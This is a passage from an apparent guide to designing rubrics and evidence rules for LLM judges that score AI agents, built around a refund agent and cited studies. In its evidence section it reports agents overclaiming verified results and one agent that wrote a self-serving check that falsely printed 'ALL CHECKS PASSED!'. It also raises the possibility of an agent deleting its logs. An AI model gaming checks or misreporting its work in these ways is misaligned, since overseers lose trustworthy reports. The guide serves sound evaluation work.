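Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a text classifier could predict an LLM judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without seeing the conversation or the answer under evaluation. They trained it on criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench and the verdicts of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which of four models had written the answers; guessing would give 0.50. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

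The judge may still have considered the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If refund agents nearly always check identity and rarely explain refusals well, anyone could predict both verdicts without reading a run.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested the judge directly. They had another model write pairs of answers, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 38% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed as it should have in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. They inspected the reversed criteria, but some may still have been faulty.

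The judge was a small model from 2024, so these rates probably don't apply to current models. The study also used written answers rather than agent runs, and it didn't compare vague criteria with precise ones. Still, it gives rubric writers a reason to try each criterion on a run that should fail it, because a long series of passes may be weak evidence that the runs met the criterion.

### Vague scope

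A criterion written in plain words can still leave unclear which steps, dates or exceptions it covers. For example, "Identity checked before account action" leaves unclear whether looking up an order counts as an action. This criterion was added after a stranger got money or details from a customer's account, so the shop could define an account action as anything that pays out money, changes the account or reveals its contents to the person asking. An agent could then look up an order before the identity check, but couldn't tell the person what it found until after the check.

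Missing exceptions can produce large errors. Rao and Callison-Burch gave an LLM judge five graded answers as examples and had it grade students' chemistry answers. On one criterion, about the charge that an atom's core exerts on its fifth electron, the judge agreed with the teaching assistants on 31 of 32 answers. On another, which gave credit for partially explaining a relationship between two kinds of energy, it agreed on only 5 of the same 32 and tended to give credit where the assistants hadn't.

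The rubric had separate criteria for partial and full explanations. The assistants seem never to have given credit for both, since no student scored more than 7.9 points, the total for all the criteria except the partial one. The judge may have treated a full explanation as also meeting the partial criterion. If so, adding "but not fully" to the partial criterion would have prevented many of the errors.

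Song and colleagues deal with scope by giving each of their 23 questions a "decide by" procedure, which tells the judge what to inspect and how to resolve ties. Four of them are:

| Question | Procedure, in brief | Doubt it settles |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agent search the web? | Compare the time of every search with the first substantive answer. Ignore how many searches there were and how good they were | Whether a poor search counts |
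| What did the agent use code for? | Choose the use most central to the result. A real calculation or check outranks printing text | What to record when code did several things |
| How did the agent handle missing information? | Find the first missing fact that could change the result, and judge the agent's first response to that gap | What to record when the agent guessed first and asked later |
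| How visible are the sources? | Read what the agent delivered to the user, not its raw search results | Whether a source counts if the agent found it but didn't cite it |

The judge must also point to the passage that decided the label, and may not guess what the agent would have done with more time. It may answer "not applicable" only when the question can't arise, such as what the agent used code for in a run without code. A hard case still gets whichever label fits best. Without this rule, judges could use "not applicable" to avoid difficult decisions, and a score that leaves out those criteria would rise or fall depending on which decisions they avoided.

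Some definitions in AgentHabit conflate a criterion that doesn't apply with one that can't be assessed. For the timing of web searches, "not applicable" means there is too little evidence to tell. A refund rubric should keep the two separate, as Rao and Callison-Burch do with their "cannot assess" verdict. The amount criterion doesn't apply when the agent correctly refuses a refund, but if the payment log is missing, the criterion applies and the judge can't assess it.

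A procedure for the refund agent's "no needless questions" could read:

1. List every question that the agent asked the customer.
2. Leave out any that the identity check requires.
3. For each of the others, look for the answer in the customer's earlier messages and in the order record.
4. If the answer to any question was already there, the run fails the criterion.

A run without questions meets this criterion, so "not applicable" would be wrong. The procedure also helps when a customer has given two different order numbers. The earlier messages don't show which one is correct, so asking isn't needless.

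Song and colleagues didn't compare judges with and without these procedures, so their agreement figures don't show how much the procedures help. The annotators who were unanimous on only 47% of labels had the procedures in front of them.

### Vague priorities

A rubric with clear criteria may still not specify how to resolve conflicts between them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way and stays within 12 words. The rubric rewards all four qualities, but each answer has only two of them. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its qualities carry weights of 0.35 each and B's carry 0.15 each, and B wins by the same margin if the weights are swapped. If the rubric states no weights, a judge that picks a winner adds its own value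 judgement about which qualities matter more.

Pan and colleagues built a test, TradeoffBench, to see how often LLM judges do this. In its main experiment, the judges received a list showing, for each of five criteria, which of two answers was better or that the two were equal, so they didn't have to read the answers. The instructions allowed a judge to pick an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to report that the rubric didn't determine a winner. The instructions explicitly banned choosing the answer that was better on more criteria.

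Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these choices depended on which answer came first. But in 577 cases a model chose the same answer in both orders, always the one that won on more criteria, so these models were following the banned majority rule.

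Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in a similar test. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. This is good evidence that capable judges can follow a stated priority rule, but reasoning doesn't supply a rule when the rubric has none.

Pan and colleagues tested that case by giving OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of conflicting answers in both orders. With the explicit rule, the model never named a winner. Without a rule, it named one in 176 of 400 judgements, although its own scores showed a conflict each time. In 119 of the 176, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The two prompts also asked for different forms of output, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

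A priority rule can't make up for disagreement about the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of chatbot answers for which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Given the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. Each time, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict.

Pan and colleagues propose stating the trade-off or letting the judge report that the rubric doesn't determine the answer. They also recommend that the judge only score the criteria and a program combine the scores. The refund rubric's weights already state the trade-off. A run with a skipped identity check scores 10 out of 12 and a run with a needless question scores 11, so the second is better. Without weights, a judge comparing the two would have to decide for itself whether security matters more than speed. However, weights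 can't express an absolute priority, which requires a separate rule such as a hard fail.

An explicitly stated trade-off can still be wrong. In a large set of human comparisons of chatbots, Pan and colleagues first named a winner only where no criteria conflicted, and 0.9% of these verdicts contradicted the rater's overall preference. They then allowed each of the four criteria a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, which decided another 756 comparisons. Of these new verdicts, 3.9% contradicted the rater's preference. That rate is still low, but it is about four times the first, and the increase is hard to see in the overall rate because there are so few new cases.

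### What precise criteria can miss

A team that replaces "professional" with "no insults and a reason for every refusal" may measure what is easy to check instead of what it cares about. High agreement between judges wouldn't reveal the mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch write that consistency "cannot establish construct validity", meaning it can't show that a criterion measures what it is supposed to.

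Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's example of a similar effect outside AI. Before rankings of American law schools became dominant, applicants typically read about the schools, visited them and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. A single ranking allowed them to skip that last step. A precise rubric could likewise lead a product team to stop asking what good service is once it has a score for it.

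Some evidence from training supports this. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model with rubric scores as the reward, and it improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format. It still failed some criteria about content and facts, though these may simply have been harder to learn, and this was only one exploratory run.

The team can reduce the risk by asking people for their overall opinion of a sample of runs, then looking for runs that meet every criterion but still seem bad. These runs may show what the rewrite left out. Overall opinions will be less consistent than scores based on the criteria, so they work better for finding gaps than for scoring runs.

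Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise a different objection, about contested words such as "fair" or "harmful". They discuss a study in which several models applied the same written principles for AI behaviour and often reached different verdicts. The study proposed refining the principles until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the models' disagreement reflects disagreement among reasonable people about what such words mean. If all the models settled on one reading, it would look like the only correct one, and nobody would notice that it was a choice.

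Pan and colleagues provide some evidence that people apply such words differently. Four people compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference. A program that picked the winner from a person's own scores contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, but in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three people's scores. Some of the difference may be due to carelessness rather than principled disagreement, but a consensus score can be a poor guide to what an individual thinks.

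A product team can reasonably answer part of this objection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, but one of their main complaints is that nobody can identify who made the choice or contest it. A shop that writes down what it means by "professional" has made the choice openly, and its staff can argue for a different definition. This is better than leaving the judge to define the word.

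Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the judge present several readings instead of one verdict when the team can't or shouldn't settle what a word means. They also describe a content-moderation system that tests each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. A refund team could do the same with paraphrases of "blames the customer".

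The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how well these methods work. The paraphrase method finds only cases where the wording changes the verdict. If a judge reads every version of "professional" in the same narrow way, the verdicts will match and no case will reach a person. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry most about this false consensus. A written definition also doesn't settle who should have a say in it. The shop's idea of professional treatment affects its customers, but they will probably never see the rubric.

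## Describing each score level with anchors

Anchors describe the behaviour that earns each score, but many rubrics use labels or examples instead. Suppose the refund agent owed a customer $86.40 and refunded $80.00, because it left out the sales tax. A rubric could define the middle score for such a run in any of these ways:

| Kind of definition | Wording for a score of 1 |
|---|---|
| Label | Partly correct |
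| Example | The agent refunded $80.00 when $86.40 was due |
| Anchor | The refund went to the right order but left out the sales tax |

*RubiSCoT* (2025), a framework for assessing academic theses with AI, likewise separates the names of levels, such as "Excellent" and "Good", from descriptors of what each level requires. With only a label, each judge has to supply the meaning. The judges in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) used a 0–5 scale on which scores from 2 up to 3 were "fair" and scores from 3 up to 4 were "good". The names don't tell a judge what a good answer has that a fair one lacks. ("Anchoring" in that title has a different meaning, the pull of an earlier score on a later one.)

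An example is as concrete as an anchor, but the judge has to work out which of its details matter. From the $80.00 refund alone, a judge could conclude that a score of 1 is for leaving out tax, or that it is for any small underpayment.

Descriptions and examples can also push judges in opposite directions. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), LLMs graded assignments from a bioinformatics course. They were stricter when they had only the rubric and too generous when they had only examples graded by teaching assistants. With both, they fell in between, which was the best result. Their classification accuracy was similar in all three cases, so the main effect was on the direction of their errors.

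### Behaviourally anchored rating scales

The psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall introduced anchors of this kind in 1963, for rating people at work. Critics of the rating scales then in use thought them too subjective. Smith and Kendall's format, now known as the behaviourally anchored rating scale, puts descriptions of behaviour next to the numbers. Developers build such a scale in five steps:

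1. People who know the job describe incidents in which someone did it well or badly.
2. The developers sort similar incidents into groups and define each group as a dimension of performance.
3. Experts receive the incidents unsorted and assign each one to a dimension. The developers discard incidents on which too few experts agree, often with a cutoff between 50% and 75%.
4. Experts rate how effective each remaining behaviour is, usually on a scale of five to nine points.
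5. The developers discard behaviours whose ratings vary widely, for example those with a standard deviation of 1.5 or more. The others become the anchors.

The third step, retranslation, is also an easy test for an agent rubric. Suppose the refund agent promises $86.40 and sends $80.00. Support staff who didn't write the rubric might disagree about whether this example belongs under the refund amount or the truthful closing message. It fails both criteria, so it would be a confusing anchor for either. A run with the wrong amount and an accurate message would be a better anchor for the refund amount.

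Later research found less benefit than this work might suggest. In a 1975 review of the studies, Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis concluded that the format's strength may lie mainly in the dimensions it produces rather than in the anchors. Raters using these scales could still be inconsistent, be too lenient, or fail to tell one dimension from another.

Anchors may also work less well outside the setting they were written for. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compared a Smith-Kendall scale imported from another setting with a simple numeric one. Raters agreed slightly more with the imported scale and felt slightly more confident. But with the numeric scale they were significantly less lenient and better at telling strong performers from weak ones. The study attributes this to the raters not having helped develop the imported scale, or to some of its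 anchors not fitting their setting. A shop that borrows another shop's refund anchors runs the same risk, especially if only the other shop refunds delivery charges.

Some similar evidence from AI suggests that the choice of dimensions matters. In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, 2026), three LLM judges scored a stock-forecasting agent's recorded decisions on six dimensions, such as how well it recovered from errors. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two judges. In pilot tests, agreement was only 0.62 with eight dimensions, and a four-dimension version lumped together failures that needed different fixes.

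*An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) presented the same dimensions with and without behavioural anchors. A team can borrow this part of the design to test whether its own anchors add anything. If judges match the human reference equally well without the anchors, the criteria alone are enough to produce that agreement.

### Anchors for the refund amount

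The refund agent's amount criterion has been pass or fail until now. It is a good candidate for a middle level because some wrong amounts have a simple cause and are easy to put right. Suppose the shop refunds the sales tax along with the item's price but, as before, keeps the delivery charge. A first version of the anchors could be:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 2 | The refund in the payment record equals the amount due |
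| 1 | The refund went to the right order, and the agent only omitted or added the delivery charge or tax |
| 0 | Anything else, including no refund |

The criterion still applies only when the agent decides to grant a refund, so "no refund" means the agent granted a refund but never sent it. The amount due also depends on that decision, even if the decision was wrong.

The criterion has a weight of 3, so a score of 2 earns 3 points, a 1 earns 1.5 and a 0 earns nothing. An agent whose only mistake is refunding the delivery charge now gets 10.5 out of 12, compared with 9 under the pass-or-fail version.

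One test of the anchors is an order with an item price of $80.00, sales tax of $6.40 and a delivery charge of $5.99. The amount due is $86.40.

| Refund | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $86.40 | Refunded the price and the tax | 2 |
| $80.00 | Left out the tax | 1 |
| $92.39 | Added the delivery charge | 1 |
| $40.00 | Refunded half the price | 0 |
| $85.99 | Left out the tax and added the delivery charge | 1 or 0 |

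The last refund is only 41 cents short, because two mistakes nearly cancel out. One judge could give it a 1 because nothing is wrong except the tax and the delivery charge. Another could give it a 0 because the anchor seems to allow only one such mistake. To settle this, the team has to decide what the middle score is for. If developers are supposed to read a 1 as meaning that there is a single, known fault to fix, this run should get a 0.

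The team can then write the boundaries as questions for the judge to answer in order:

1. Does the refund equal the amount due? If so, the score is 2.
2. Did the refund go to the right order, and does it differ from the amount due by exactly the tax or exactly the delivery charge? If so, the score is 1.
3. Otherwise, the score is 0.

Every refund now gets exactly one score, so the judge never has to choose between two descriptions. Putting the closest miss next to the boundary as an example also helps: "$85.99 scores 0, because the agent made both mistakes."

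These anchors rank mistakes by kind rather than size. An agent that rounds $86.40 down to $86.00 gets a 0, while one that leaves out $6.40 in tax gets a 1. A shop that cares more about the size of the error could give a 1 to any refund within a dollar of the amount due. But the $85.99 refund would then also get a 1, and the developer could no longer tell from the score what went wrong.

In the payment outage described earlier, the payment record shows no refund, so the third step gives a 0 even though the agent did nothing wrong. The team can add a rule that if the payment system fails despite a retry, the judge scores the amount the agent submitted.

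When the boundaries are this exact, a program can compare the numbers, though a judge may still have to read the transcript to find out whether the agent decided to grant a refund. Other criteria rarely allow such exact boundaries, and the team usually has to revise its anchors after comparing the scores with human grades.

### Two levels or more

Two levels are enough when the team would treat every failure the same way. For example, the agent either checked the customer's identity before acting on the account or it didn't, and a score for nearly checking wouldn't be useful. A middle level is worth adding if runs often fall between the other two, the team would respond to those runs differently, and judges can tell them apart from the runs above and below. If a shop's middle level is for refunds that are wrong by exactly the tax or the delivery charge, and none appear in the first few hundred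 runs, the shop can drop that level.

Trying to write the anchors is a good way to find out how many levels a criterion has. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) includes rubrics that the developers of a multilingual model family wrote for LLM judges. They started with five described levels per criterion, but used two for some criteria because the differences were so fine that even human experts found it hard to choose a score. If the only available description of a 4 is "better than a 3 but not quite a 5", the scale probably has too many levels. Al Ridhawi and colleagues chose a 1–5 scale because judges agreed less on a 1–10 scale in preliminary tests.

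*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* seems to support short scales too. It found that people and LLMs agreed most closely on a 0–5 scale. Six LLMs and 12 graduate students rated 150 items, with tasks such as judging the toxicity of a sentence or the quality of a summary. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

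But this study tested only the numeric range. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so even there they had far more than six scores to choose from. The prompts listed factors to consider, and some labelled bands of scores with words such as "Good", but none had anchors. Agreement also depended much more on the task than on the range. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for the similarity of two sentences and 0.517 for open-ended chatbot answers. Agreement on the chatbot answers was highest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.570.

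A larger comparison favoured finer scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Each model used every combination of four numeric ranges and three prompts of increasing detail, which made 120 designs per task. They converted every score to a 1–7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 or 15 people.

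| Range the judge used | Average error per sentence, in points on the 1–7 scale |
|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.43 |
| 0–1, with decimals | 0.44 |
| 1–7 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.58 |

The finer scales had a built-in advantage because the average of 15 people's ratings is rarely a whole number, and judges on the two coarser scales could give only whole numbers. This may be why the results differ from those of the earlier study, which allowed fractions on every scale. Neither study shows that a judge can reliably tell a hundred levels of quality apart.

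The −3 to 3 scale did worst because judges overrated toxicity on it by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think judges treated the zero as "neutral". But for the human raters, the middle of the toxicity scale meant "moderately toxic". A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 to mean neutral therefore rates it as moderately toxic. More detailed prompts reduced the problem. If a rubric doesn't define the middle of its scale, judges may infer a meaning from the number itself.

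### Experiments on score descriptions

The most direct test of anchors comes from Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to grade written answers from BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark of tasks such as reasoning and following instructions. The full prompt contained a reference answer, a statement of what to evaluate, and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The researchers removed parts of it and measured the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores:

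| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Here "criteria" covers both the statement of what to evaluate and the five score descriptions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the anchors. It does show that the weaker judge depended more on written guidance. Removing the criteria didn't make the judges erratic, so a judge can be consistent and still move away from human opinion. When GPT-4o scored the same answers five times, the alpha between its scores was 0.908 with the criteria and 0.909 without them.

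A second experiment kept the statement of what to evaluate and removed only some of the score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though it was only slightly higher than when all five were described. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the value of describing the intermediate scores needs rethinking.

This is evidence against writing an anchor for every level, but correlation may not be the right test for every rubric. It measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones, not whether they match. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would still correlate perfectly with the human scores. The refund agent's score depends on the exact level, because a 1 earns 1.5 points and a 0 earns none.

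The criterion also determines whether the middle of the scale needs an anchor. Clarity, for example, comes in degrees, so a judge who knows what the best and worst explanations look like can place others in between. Al Ridhawi and colleagues described specific behaviour for the lowest and highest scores in their rubric. An agent gets a 1 for adapting to the market if it freezes its settings or changes them wildly, and a 5 if it makes proportionate adjustments within one or two days. The scores in between have general descriptions, such as acceptable performance with some weaknesses for a 3.

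The refund amount is different because its middle level follows a rule that judges can't work out from the levels above and below it. A judge who knew only that a 2 means the right amount and a 0 means no refund might well give the $40.00 refund a 1.

Describing every level is also useful even if it doesn't improve agreement, because it makes clear what each score means. The Salamandra developers wrote descriptions for this reason, although they knew of studies in which judges without them agreed better with people. A developer who sees a 1 for the refund amount knows to check how the agent handles tax and delivery charges, but wouldn't know that from a score of "partly correct".

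More detail doesn't always help. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), three of four LLMs graded essays about as well with a simplified rubric as with a detailed one, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse with the detailed one. Weighted kappa agreement with the human grades was around 0.6, compared with a typical 0.8–0.9 for human experts.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also varied the amount of detail in their rating prompts. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task and the scale. The next added fuller instructions and three examples. The longest had instructions for each score, along with scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. For toxicity, agreement with people rose from an alpha of 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.916 with the next and 0.941 with the longest. For sentiment, it stayed at about 0.96 with all three. The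 longest prompt changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the gain for toxicity to the anchors alone.

Anchors are probably most useful where the standard is specific to the product. For example, a model can't predict that a particular shop gives half credit for leaving out the tax. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using little detail where possible, which makes sense for sentiment because a model can already identify positive sentences.

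In a separate task, the same ten models judged whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct. Detail changed the kind of mistakes they made more than the number:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | about 330 | about 76 |
| Longest | 96.0% | about 249 | about 226 |

Each row covers 12,000 verdicts. Under the longest prompt, judges had to check the reasoning behind an answer and fail it for a single critical error, which may explain the extra strictness. The verdicts treated as correct came partly from the judges' own majority opinion, so the exact counts are uncertain. A team that adds detail to a rubric should count wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs separately, because the balance between them can shift a lot while accuracy barely changes.

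Giving the judge the correct answer can matter as much as the wording of the scale. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), LLMs rated answers to benchmark questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the solution, they gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. With the solution, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap grew from 1.59 points to 3.30. A judge scoring refund amounts should likewise receive the amount due, which a program can calculate from the order record.

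### Anchors for agent runs

The experiments on score descriptions and numeric range all used written text. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested anchors on agent runs. In each of its 4,335 tasks, an agent has to choose between two values, such as loyalty and fairness, without being told that this is the test. The rubric for each task lists behaviours that would favour one value or the other. Each item has a weight, a question, and an anchor for each of the scores 2, 1 and 0. An LLM wrote the rubrics from a template, and psychologists reviewed them all, repairing 327 and rewriting 46.

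An LLM judge scores each item, and a formula combines the scores for each value:

value score = 10 × sum of (weight × item score) / (2 × sum of weights)

The 2 in the denominator is the highest score an item can get. The refund rubric's points work the same way, except that 12 replaces 10 and each pass-or-fail criterion scores either 2 or 0.

To check the judge, three psychologists independently scored 100 runs with the same rubrics. Across 1,080 items, the judge and the psychologists gave the same score 91.8% of the time. The average difference was 0.09 points, so nearly all disagreements were by a single level. Some may be random, since the judge gave items the same score only 94.8% of the time when it graded the same runs repeatedly.

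Dong and colleagues showed that an LLM can apply three anchored levels to agent runs much as people do, although the 91.8% figure isn't corrected for chance. They didn't test a version without anchors, so their result doesn't show how much the anchors contributed.

In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2, so the judge sometimes gave full credit for behaviour that only partly met the anchor. This may be partly because the psychologists had been told to give the lower defensible score in ambiguous cases.

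Another possible cause is the general guidance on the psychologists' scoring sheet, which defined a 1 as either partly meeting the criterion or giving incomplete or ambiguous evidence. It would be clearer to use a 1 only for partial success and the "cannot assess" verdict for missing evidence.

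## Stating what evidence a score must rest on

Clear anchors don't help a judge who looks in the wrong place. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that it has refunded $86.40 but never sends the money. A judge who scores the refund amount from that message gives a 2, and one who opens the payment record gives a 0. An evidence requirement prevents this by stating four things:

1. Which record the judge must inspect.
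2. What the judge must cite from it.
3. Which record prevails if two of them conflict.
4. What the judge should do if the evidence is missing.

The first part can be very short. Learning Commons publishes rubrics for AI-generated lesson plans and a prompt for the LLM judge that grades the plans. The judge receives the lesson-plan documents and the accompanying chat response. The prompt has the judge score one group of criteria on the chat response and all the others on the documents, where the content must be present and "not merely claimed in the chat response". *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks submitted by real users, similarly tells judges to score what the agent delivered rather than what it promised.

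### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages | What the agent told the customer | That it was true |
| Tool calls | What the agent tried to do, and in what order | That it worked |
| Tool results | What the software returned at that moment | That the effect lasted |
| Files | What the agent saved | Whether the contents are correct |
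| End state | What is true after the run | Which steps led there |

The agent's own claims are the weakest evidence of what it achieved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate computers and phones. It labels evidence "attested" if it shows the state of the task, and "asserted" if it only records what the agent intended or claimed. The verifier can use an assertion to decide where to look, but can't rely on it alone to establish that the agent met a requirement. *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates agents that work through graphical interfaces, similarly counts the agent's written reasoning as evidence only if the information is also visible on the screen.

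Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, found overclaiming on command-line tasks too. They had an LLM judge read runs on 36 difficult tasks. The judge found that the agent had claimed more than its checks showed, or presented assumptions as verified, in 28% of runs by the model K2-Horizon and 69% of runs by the smaller Qwen3.6.

Tool results are stronger evidence because software produces them, but they can repeat the agent's mistake. In one run that Bhandari and colleagues describe, the agent had to merge user data and label the values "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". It labelled them "a", "b" and "c" instead, then wrote a check that looked for those labels. The check printed "ALL CHECKS PASSED!" and the agent submitted its work, which failed the benchmark's own test.

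Using records that the agent didn't write avoids this problem. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, keeps three separate records of each run: a trace of the agent's steps, logs from the services it called, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. For the refund agent, these would be the transcript, the payment provider's log and the shop's database.

The best evidence depends on the criterion. The payment record best shows whether the customer received money, while the order of the tool calls best shows whether the identity check came first. Each criterion should therefore state which record takes priority when records conflict.

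Suppose the refund tool returned "success" but the payment record contains no refund, and the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. The judge should rely on the payment record and fail the closing message. It should also report the conflict, because the developer needs to fix the tool rather than the agent.

The judge must also receive the record that the requirement names. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on written answers rather than agent runs. Three LLM judges checked claims with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.57–0.59 without the source and 0.78–0.80 with it. The cheapest judge with the source was therefore more accurate than the most expensive judge without it, which cost at least ten times as much.

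Extra material can make judges miss errors. In the same study, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors they found with the full source. Adding ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. An evidence requirement should therefore name a specific message or log entry where possible, much as Rosset and colleagues select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

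Kumar and colleagues also found that adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed most of the precision gained from the article. References did help on questions with a single right answer. These findings support giving the refund judge the amount due, but not a reference closing message, which might lead it to penalize other truthful wordings.

### When evidence is missing

A judge that can't find an identity check might report that the agent skipped it. But the log may be incomplete, or the judge may have failed to open it. The rubric should give each situation its own verdict:

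| Situation | Example | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not do it | The complete list of tool calls contains no identity check | Fail, or the lowest score | Fix the agent |
| The record does not show it | The payment log ends before the agent issued the refund | Cannot assess | Find the rest of the log |
| The judge could not open the record | The database connection timed out | None | Try again, then ask a person |

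A missing entry proves that the agent didn't take an action only if that action would have left an entry and the judge searched the right place. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that answer questions from company records, holds agents to this standard. It describes an agent that reports no review of an incident exists without searching where the company keeps such reviews. A judge that fails an agent for a missing entry should likewise cite both the search and its empty result.

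The team can decide most of these cases before it sees any runs. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge plans a test situation for an agent and states in advance what would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence. A rubric writer can also state this in advance for each criterion.

VeriCUA has strict rules for uncertain cases. It marks a requirement as unmet only if separate checks agree, and leaves it as unknown if the evidence doesn't settle it. A run fails if any mandatory requirement is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, the verifier abstains when it has live access to the machine. Sun and colleagues compared it with an LLM judge that had only the observations supplied to it and had to decide every run:

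| | Phone tasks (AndroidWorld) | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% |
| Accuracy on those runs | 95.1% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on all runs, counting abstentions as fails | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| LLM judge's accuracy on all runs | 78.4% | 73.4% |

VeriCUA also passed about half as many failed runs as the LLM judge. On the desktop tasks, however, it recognized slightly fewer of the successful runs, 71% compared with 75%. The higher accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the abstention rule, because VeriCUA could also query files and databases.

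Many rubrics have no verdict for missing evidence. Dong and colleagues, for example, require a score of 0, 1 or 2 even when the evidence is insufficient. The result then depends on the rubric's default. Bhandari and colleagues' judge flags bad behaviour only if it finds specific evidence, so gaps in the record favour the agent. The Learning Commons prompt fails any criterion that the documents don't clearly and fully meet, so gaps count against the model. Either default can be reasonable, but a rubric that mixes them is hard to interpret. For example, if the transcript were empty, it would fail the agent for not checking identity but pass it for not insulting anyone.

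The team also needs to decide how a "cannot assess" rating affects the final score. Suppose a run earns all 9 points on the other four criteria of the refund rubric, but the judge can't assess the closing message. Leaving that criterion out gives 9/9, or 100%, while counting it as failed gives 9/12, or 75%. The accurate result is a range of 75–100%, which a person can narrow by finding the missing record if the decision depends on it.

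Leaving the criterion out would also reward an agent that deletes its own logs. If the agent is responsible for keeping a record, that duty should be a separate criterion.

When a run is incomplete, K-Bench tells the judge to score the work that exists, give no credit for what might have followed, and tag the run as cut off.

### The refund agent's closing message

The evidence requirement for "truthful closing message" could read:

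1. Quote every statement about the refund in the agent's last message to the customer.
2. For each statement, cite the matching entry in the payment record, with its order number, amount, status and time. If there is no entry, cite the search for that order.
3. If a tool result and the payment record disagree, use the payment record as it stood when the agent sent the message, and report the conflict.
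4. Pass the criterion only if every statement matches.
5. If the payment record doesn't cover the time of the message, answer "cannot assess". If it won't open, give no verdict and report the error.

The requirement uses the payment record from the time of the message so that a refund reversed a day later doesn't make a truthful message false. For a refund of $86.40, the verdicts would be:

| Closing message | Payment record | Verdict |
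|---|---|---|
| "I've refunded $86.40." | $86.40, completed | Pass |
| "I've refunded $86.40." | $80.00, completed | Fail |
| "I've refunded $86.40." | Complete, with no refund for this order | Fail |
| "The payment system is down, so your refund hasn't gone through." | Complete, with no refund for this order | Pass |
| "I've refunded $86.40." | Ends an hour before the message | Cannot assess |
| "I've refunded $86.40." | Won't open | None |

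An exact quotation matters because a judge working from a paraphrase could miss small differences in wording that can change the verdict. While a refund is pending, "I've submitted your refund" is true, but "the money is in your account" isn't.

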